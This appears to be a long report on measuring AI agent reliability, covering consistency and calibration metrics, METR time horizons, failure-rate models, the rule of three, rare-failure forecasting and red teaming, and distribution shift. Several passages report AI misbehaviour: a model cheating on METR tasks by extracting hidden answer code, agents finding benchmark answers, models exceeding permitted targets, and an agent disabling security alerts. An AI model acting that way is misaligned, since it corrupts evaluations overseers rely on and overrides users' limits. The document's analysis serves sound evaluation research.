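The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because the most serious violations are rare, and an average would hide them. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions and causes a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks. Its safety score is 0.99, so including safety would raise its overall score to about 0.85. The team therefore treats safety as a separate condition that an agent must meet. (Failures too rare to appear in a test at all need other methods.)

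### What 15 models scored

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors. The table shows three of the 15 agents on the tracker's leaderboard.

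| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Safety (scored separately) | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Accuracy varied by more than 60 percentage points, while reliability varied by only 0.18. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

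The raw ranges exaggerate the contrast, because even the weakest agent had a reliability of 0.69, which left less room to improve. From the lowest result to the highest, the gap to a perfect score shrinks by about 76% for accuracy and about 58% for reliability. Reliability still lags, but by less than the raw ranges suggest.

However, some of the gain in reliability is a gain in accuracy. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference in reliability between the least accurate agent and the most reliable one. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent can raise its score just by getting more answers right. Outcome consistency also tends to rise as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 on outcome consistency, higher than most of the others, because it failed so regularly.

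The individual metrics are therefore more informative than the total. Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but many were surprisingly sensitive to rewording. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents also tended to take the same types of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

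These results come from two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. The team turned off randomness in the models' output where possible, so agents with ordinary settings may be less consistent. While preparing the final version, the team discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file and on public websites, and blocked access to both.

### Whether a model knows when it is wrong

An unreliable agent is much safer to use if it can warn people when it is likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task, then checked two properties of the ratings.

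Calibration is the match between confidence and success. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. To measure it, the team sorted answers into groups with similar confidence and calculated

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence. If an agent is 90% confident about every answer but right only 55% of the time, it scores 0.65.

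Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence ratings separate its successes from its failures. It is measured as the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify which tasks it got wrong.

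Calibration scores on the tracker range from 0.36 to 0.93, and newer models generally do better. Discrimination scores range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent has the lowest. If that agent succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks and its owner has time to check only 20, choosing at random would catch about four of the 20 failures. Perfect discrimination would catch all 20, but at 0.54 the agent's own confidence ratings would probably do little better than random choice.

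The accuracy of agents' self-reported confidence also depends on the setting. On τ-bench, every agent was severely overconfident, and excluding low-confidence answers hardly improved accuracy for most of them. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. Self-reported confidence is only one possible signal. Developers can also read a model's internal probabilities or train a separate predictor of failure, but most customers lack access to the internals these methods require.

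### Why models make up answers

Fabricated answers, often called hallucinations, are false statements that a model presents as fact. Pan and colleagues cite a report, prepared for the government by Deloitte Australia, that contained references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Agents can also fabricate when a tool fails. If a web page doesn't load, a poor agent may invent its contents.

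Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations begin partly in pre-training, when a model learns to produce plausible text. Unlike spelling, a stranger's birthday follows no pattern that a model can learn from other examples, so a model that has rarely seen the date can only guess. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

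Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always earns zero. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose ones that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 75%, so the best strategy is to answer when confidence is above the threshold and otherwise abstain.

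Deducting three points for each wrong answer can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the first model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly, while the second answers 55 correctly and 10 incorrectly and declines the other 35. The first model's accuracy is five percentage points higher, but with the penalty it scores −60 and the second scores 25.

Pan and colleagues similarly argue that a system should get credit for abstaining or asking a person for help when it lacks support for an answer. That credit needs a limit, since a model that declined every question would never fabricate anything. A useful assessment reports the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. A fabrication rate alone means little, because it depends on how hard the questions were and how often the model declined.

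### Time horizons at different success rates

Long tasks offer more opportunities to fail. METR summarises performance on them with a time horizon, as AISI does for cyber tasks, and likewise measures task length by the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

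P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

P(t) is the probability of success on a task of length t, T is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply this probability falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve falls to 80%.

An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the 80% horizon followed a similar trend. A headline that an agent can do "five-hour tasks" may therefore mean that it completes half of the five-hour tasks in METR's suite and 80% of the one-hour tasks.

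A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether the agent is more like A or B. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would all have succeeded on fewer than 2% of them. GPT-5's pass^8 on these tasks would be at least a third, compared with 0.4% for an agent with a 50% chance on every task.

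### The constant-failure-rate model

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. The alternative is to calculate it from a theory of how agents fail. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, recalls the simplest such theory, which he had proposed earlier. An agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The 50% horizon T is then the agent's half-life, and

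P(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

To find the longest task that an agent completes with probability p, solve for t:

t = T × ln(1/p) / ln 2

The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about 0.32 of its 50% horizon. For 99% success, it is about one sixty-ninth, because a chain of 69 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, succeeds about half the time. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would therefore have an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes.

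The theory requires the rate of fatal mistakes to stay the same throughout the task, but it allows an agent to make mistakes and recover from them. If the agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and corrects half of its mistakes, the rate of fatal mistakes falls to 0.5% and the half-life doubles to about 138 steps.

### Where the constant rate fails

METR's data don't fit that assumption very well. A constant rate predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but METR's original study found about a fifth. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

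P(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the next. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted that this was strong evidence against his constant-rate model. The table shows what different values of k would mean for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

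| Value of k | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes | 6% |
| 0.6 (many AI agents) | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 28 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 31% |

A falling failure rate makes very long tasks more reliable, and short ones less reliable, than they would be at a constant rate. Hamilton suggests that people correct their errors better than AI systems do, so once they understand a task and survive the first few minutes, they rarely fail later. This is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues listed difficulty recovering from basic errors in long workflows as a weakness of leading systems. Hamilton also found that newer models had lower failure rates overall but no clear improvement in k.

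However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve without any recovery from errors. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of the agent failing in each minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average failure rate starts at 5.5% per minute. After 30 minutes, most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and the rate has fallen to about 1.5%, even though the agent hasn't corrected any mistakes. GPT-5 always passed or always failed many tasks, which suggests that such differences between tasks are large. To measure recovery directly, testers could insert the same error at a known point in many runs and count how often the agent repairs it.

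The curves are even less trustworthy at their far ends. The table implies that a person with a 10-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks shorter than half a second, which is hard to believe. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fitted the data about equally well, each doing better for seven models. Yet according to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's does. Hamilton estimates that testers would need more than 10,000 tasks to tell the two curves apart at very low failure rates.

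METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. This could be true even though nobody knows how long the 99% horizon is, because every horizon doubles at the same time if k stays the same as models improve. The 99% horizon would still need about 10 doublings to reach the present 50% horizon if k is 0.6, or about six if the failure rate is constant. At seven months per doubling, that would take roughly six years or three and a half years, respectively.

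### From test horizons to real work

Even the 50% horizon has become hard to measure for the best models. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were too few failures to show where its ability ended. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most relevant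 to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Real work may be much less forgiving than METR's tests, so success rates on them may be a poor guide to how agents perform when a mistake can't be undone. METR acknowledges that its tasks are unusually tidy, a point Witkin emphasises in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score them automatically, they don't involve other agents, and few of them penalise mistakes. An agent may recover from a faulty edit by undoing it and trying again, but it can't recover from deleting a company's only copy of a database.

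Records from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 commentary by Naam, uses figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of internal tasks that their models complete 80% of the time. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, it estimates about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons projected from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

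Part of this difference comes from how METR measures task length. It pays people who are new to each project, and an expert who knows the work might finish up to 10 times faster. Correcting for a factor of 10 would still leave the projections about three to four times too long. The rest could reflect messier work, or employees giving models the tasks they are least sure the models can do. A commentator calculated these ratios from company data, so their exact size is less certain than the direction of the difference.

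### Whether reliability follows capability

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, in response to people who expect the problem to disappear as models improve. They say that no current agent has reached perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and that researchers keep introducing harder ones. Meanwhile, two models with the same accuracy can need very different precautions, as agents A and B do.

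There is nevertheless good evidence that accuracy and reliability improve together. Across the 15 agents on the Princeton tracker, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, although part of it comes from how the scores are calculated. Agents with 10 points more accuracy tend to score about 0.03 higher on reliability. The length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time has grown about as fast as the length they complete 50% of the time, so a task that agents once completed half the time often becomes one they complete most of the time. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier.

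Newer models have also improved sharply on particular failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, prompted by the Hugging Face incident, that checks whether a model will go beyond its permitted target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI designed the test around a known problem, so the result is better evidence that developers can fix a failure they have identified than that newer models fail less in every way.

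Other results from 2026 fit the optimistic view less well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of general capability. On the Princeton tracker, the most accurate agent was the worst at telling its successes from its failures.

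Greater capability therefore seems to make failures less frequent on a given task without reliably making the remaining ones easier to predict. Users may not notice fewer failures if they also give the more capable model longer tasks. If a new model fails half as often per hour but its tasks are twice as long, the same share of tasks will fail, assuming a constant failure rate. Longer tasks also tend to be less closely supervised. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable if it acts alone.

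## Putting a limit on rare failures

The most serious failures may be too rare to occur in a test, yet an assessor who sees none still has to judge how often the model might fail in use. A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, though it can't show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p on every use, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

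(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 trials without a failure is 3/300, or 1%. A model with a failure rate above 1% would pass such a test less than 5% of the time, but one that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass it 74% of the time. The table shows what the limit would mean for a model with 100 million uses a day.

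| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

To show that a model will fail less than once on average over some period, testers need three times as many failure-free trials as the model will have uses in that period. A model used 100 million times a day for a year would need about 110 billion such trials. That volume of use is modest, since people and programs query language models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026).

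Most testers would run out of money long before that. At $10 a run, the average for AISI's long cyber runs, three million trials would cost $30 million. A single failure among them would also raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need another 1.7 million trials without a failure to bring the limit back to one in a million.

### How the assumptions break

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and come from real use, that the grading is correct, and that the model stays the same. All four assumptions are hard to meet with general-purpose AI.

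Trials are not independent when testers reuse prompts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that failures clustered on a few values. On one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when one fraction in the problem was 2/7. Clustering is not a problem if testers draw a new prompt for every trial from the full range of use. But running 300 prompts 10,000 times each does not produce three million independent trials. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers a failure, there is a 74% chance that the 300 include no such prompt, however often the testers run them.

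Even prompts from real use go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more within the life of one ChatGPT model than between one model and the next, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this. Their sample also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so its rates may not apply to them. Attackers are a harder problem, because someone who finds a prompt that works can repeat and share it. A failure that ordinary users would meet once in a million uses can then become routine.

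If a grader catches only a share s of failures, the limit becomes 3/(s × n), so a grader that misses half the failures doubles the limit. False alarms add work, because people have to separate them from real failures. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000. In three million trials, it would flag about 300 good answers and at most a handful of real failures.

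Finally, developers keep changing their products. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs results from the exact configuration in use, because a new prompt, tool or model version can invalidate earlier evidence. A developer that updates its system every month may never have time to run three million trials on any one version.

Williams and colleagues allowed for some of these problems when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT traffic. The rule of three would give a limit of about one in 230,000. But they assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such behaviours. This raises the limit to about 20 divided by the number of samples, or one in 35,000. At 100 million uses a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur almost 2,900 times a day.

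Forecasting a new model's behaviour by replaying old conversations with it also misses very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest failure rate this method can measure at about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

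### What aviation software showed in 1993

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. A common requirement for civil airliners allowed fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that this requirement still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

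In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. With one copy of the system running, the expected wait for a single failure would be 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still be 114 years.

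Developers hoped to do better by repairing each bug they found and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and those that cause rare failures remain. In one military-style command and control system, almost 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures by a factor of less than four. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one. They conclude that no existing method could validate very high reliability in complex software before use.

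Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once and finish many trials in seconds. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers had made much larger tests feasible, but point out that other doubts then limit what the tests can show, such as whether the test environment is realistic and whether the program that judges the answers is right. These doubts are particularly serious for AI, where the judge is often another fallible model.

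Since 1993, the debate has been about what other evidence can add. Safety standards call for stricter engineering practices in more critical software, but according to Littlewood and Strigini, experts still couldn't agree on what failure rate those practices establish. Mathematical proof can support a claim that a program has no faults of a certain kind, but nobody had collected figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Some engineers wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults altogether. Others argued that since nobody could demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, regulators were right to certify aircraft without such a demonstration.

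Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions and want the estimate to include the doubt about the argument behind it. Suppose an argument supports a failure rate of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a mistake and the true rate is one in 100,000. The average rate is then about one in 10 million, which is 100 times the claimed figure. The chance of a mistake may be even higher than 1%. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini noted that expensive analyses of this kind often prove wrong.

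The two researchers also deny ever setting one numerical limit for all software. A nuclear protection system may need only a few lines of code, which engineers can examine completely, while nobody can examine a general-purpose model that thoroughly. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, asks whether a system can be safe without ultra-reliable software. In an AI product, for example, a short program that blocks large payments is much easier to verify than the model that requests them.

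### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A model may refuse two dangerous requests at first, but might comply with one on the hundredth attempt and the other on the millionth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this difference to predict failures. They call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, and forecast how high it will be for the riskiest prompts in a much larger set than the one tested.

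Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics they rely on, concerns the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of only three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If p(n) is the level that only one prompt in n reaches, the Gumbel pattern implies a straight line for large n:

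−ln(−ln p(n)) = a + b × ln n

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the result back into a probability.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and if the trend follows a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore about 0.2% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. This forecast can be made even if none of the 1,000 test prompts produced a harmful answer.

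The team, mostly at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote up to 100,000 requests for each. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them and checked the forecasts against 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50, because the forecasts that missed were far off.

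Underestimates are the more dangerous error, and they occurred in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of just the ten riskiest, underestimated in 72% of cases.

These forecasts fail if the prompts in use differ from those in the test, which is likely when attackers adapt. Each forecast also relies on a line fitted to only ten data points, so another sample of prompts could give a noticeably different line. If the worst failures come from a kind of prompt missing from the test, the line is fitted to the wrong prompts. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses spans six.

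Most of their experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this takes little computation. Angell and colleagues extended the work in 2026 by estimating the chance of any harmful answer to a given prompt. When they tried each of 313 dangerous requests once, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 attempts at each, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Rewording a request, even without any intent to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low probability for one wording is weak evidence of a low probability for another.

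### Why search finds failures but not their rate

Red teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a model fail, finds rare failures much faster than random sampling, but it doesn't measure how often they happen in ordinary use. If a red team breaks a model in 50 of 1,000 attempts, the 5% failure rate applies only to the red team's prompts, and ordinary users may type such prompts constantly or never.

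Testers can recover a rate if they know how much more often they tried each kind of prompt than users would. Importance sampling does this by giving each failure a weight:

weight = probability of the prompt in real use ÷ probability of the prompt in the test

Suppose a certain kind of prompt makes up one in 10,000 real uses, but testers make it half of a 1,000-trial test. The model fails on 200 of those 500 prompts and on none of the other 500. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate in real use is 200 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000, or one in 25,000. Random sampling would take about 25,000 trials, on average, to find one such failure.

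The estimate covers only the failures the testers knew where to look for. By the rule of three, the 500 clean trials on other prompts are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%, 150 times the estimate. Directed search can therefore measure a known weakness precisely without putting a tight limit on the total failure rate.

Kim and colleagues automated the choice of prompts. Their method learns which inputs cause failures, tests more of them, and weights the results to correct for this oversampling. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for the same precision. It also distinguished between two models that both scored above 99.9% on a problem but had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. However, each problem had only about 100,000 versions, which the researchers could list in advance, and they excluded model and problem combinations with too few failures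 to study.

Angell and colleagues apply the same weighting to answers. They shift a model's activations to create an unsafe version, sample from it, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often rare failures occur using only a model's answers. Their method works only for failures that come in degrees, such as the one they studied, answers that run on far too long. They began with 1,000 random prompts, kept the 100 that led to the longest answers, and generated variations whose answers were at least as long. Each round narrows the search to the worst tenth of the previous group. With Claude Sonnet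 4.6, about a third of the answers reached 20,000 tokens after three rounds, so the estimated rate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or one in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries. Random sampling would have found about one such answer with the same number.

The prompts in that experiment were artificial strings of tokens, chosen with the help of a small language model. When the researchers used a different small model, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100, so they warn against reading the figures as rates in real use. The method gives a precise estimate for a specified set of prompts, but applying that estimate to real use would require evidence that people write similar prompts.

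For some decisions, the failure rate hardly matters. If a red team finds a prompt that reliably produces instructions for a biological weapon, the developer should fix the problem even if no ordinary user would type that prompt, because an attacker might. A search that finds nothing is much less informative. Jones and colleagues note that search methods can miss a behaviour by looking in the wrong place or stopping too early. The rule of three cannot put a limit on the failure rate here, because the attempts were not a random sample.

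## Testing behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Testers who find no failures in a random sample of today's prompts can put an upper limit on a model's failure rate, but that limit holds only while later prompts resemble the sample. Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs used to train or test a model and the inputs it receives later, which are called out of distribution. Nobody can test a model in every situation, so a central research question for OpenAI is how well its alignment measurements carry over to unfamiliar ones.

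### Four kinds of distribution shift

Different kinds of shift need different tests. The table gives examples for an assistant that sorts patients' messages by urgency.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | Phrasing, spelling, language or format, but not the meaning | A patient writes in slang with many spelling mistakes |
| New content | The subject matter | Patients describe a disease that appeared after training |
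| New environment | The tools, permissions or people around the task | The hospital lets the assistant send ambulances itself |
| Inputs chosen by an adversary | Whatever makes the model fail | A patient learns which words move a message to the front of the queue |

New wording is the easiest kind of unfamiliar input to test, because testers can reword questions whose answers they already know. Many of the agents on the Princeton tracker were surprisingly sensitive even to rewording.

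Testing new content is harder because testers often don't know which subjects their benchmarks leave out. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) mapped the coverage of ten benchmarks using concepts that software had extracted from inside Llama-3.1-8B. Discussions of English football were among the most heavily covered concepts, while 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, were missing. Some of the least covered concerned the assistant's own role, such as keeping professional boundaries when a user asks it to roleplay. The method can't find a gap if the extracted list lacks the relevant concept. An overall score can also hide a weak subject. The paper cites an analysis of a mathematics benchmark in which the overall score was 54% but scores on individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%.

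A familiar instruction can have different effects in a new environment. In a case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from a monitoring system and disabled security alerts. A test of whether the agent obeys instructions about messages could easily have missed this problem, which arose because some of the messages were also security alerts.

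Inputs chosen by an adversary differ from the other three kinds because they need not be common, or even likely.

### How shortcuts pass ordinary tests

A model can rely on the wrong feature of its inputs and still do well on a test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. In one of its examples, a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. The network had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was much more common at some hospitals than at others.

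A shortcut like this develops in several steps:

1. The training data contain a feature that accompanies the right answer without being a reason for it. Here, the token indicates a hospital with many pneumonia patients.
2. Training strengthens whatever reduces errors. The token looks much the same on every scan, so it is easier to detect than a faint shadow on a lung.
3. Once the token accounts for most of the answers, fewer errors remain to push the network towards learning about lungs.
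4. The developer tests the network on scans held back from the same collection. They contain the same tokens, so the shortcut works there too.
5. The network moves to a hospital where the token is absent or means something else, and its accuracy falls.

Suppose two hospitals each supply half the scans, and pneumonia appears in 80% of the scans from the first and 5% of those from the second. A network that only identifies the hospital, then diagnoses pneumonia in every scan from the first and none from the second, would be right 87.5% of the time. At a third hospital whose scans have no token, it would give every patient the same answer. Testing it on another million scans from the original two hospitals would measure its accuracy there more precisely but wouldn't reveal the problem. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend making out-of-distribution tests a routine part of evaluation.

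### Why models with equal scores can behave differently

Many rules often fit the training data equally well, and small details of training determine which one a model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave very differently on data from other sources.

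A model with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose it calculates

answer = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The right answer is always x₁, but in the training data x₂ always equals x₁, so any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect answers on that data. Because the two inputs are equal, ordinary training changes both weights by the same amount at each step, and the difference between them never changes. A run that starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.3 ends with 0.8 and 0.2, while one that starts with −0.3 and 0.3 ends with 0.2 and 0.8.

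Both models get a perfect score on any test where x₁ and x₂ are equal. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the right answer is 1, but the models give 0.8 and 0.2. They differ only because they started from different random weights.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in full-sized networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier with different random seeds. The copies had almost the same accuracy on the standard test, but their accuracy varied much more on degraded images, such as heavily pixelated ones. Networks that detect eye disease also differed more on photographs from a camera type missing from their training data.

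A language model's values can be underspecified too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one model on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux, to pro-American values, and another on documents that attributed them to affordability. They then fine-tuned both models identically on those preferences. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter*, the first model then favoured pro-American positions on policy questions, while the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion. Testing the models only on cheese could not have predicted either result.

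An assessor cannot assume that a retrained model will handle unfamiliar inputs as the old one did just because the two models have the same benchmark scores.

### How to run a perturbation test

Testers can use a perturbation test to find out whether a model relies on a particular feature of a question. They change only that feature in each question, keeping the correct answer the same, and compare the model's answers to the original and changed versions.

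The feature should be one that ought not to matter, such as a patient's name or the order of the facts. Testers then need to confirm that the changed question still has the same answer, ideally by giving it to people who haven't seen the original. They run both versions with the same settings and count two kinds of change. With n pairs, let b be the number that the model gets right only in the original version, and c the number it gets right only in the changed version. Then

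drop in accuracy = (b − c) / n

share of results that changed = (b + c) / n

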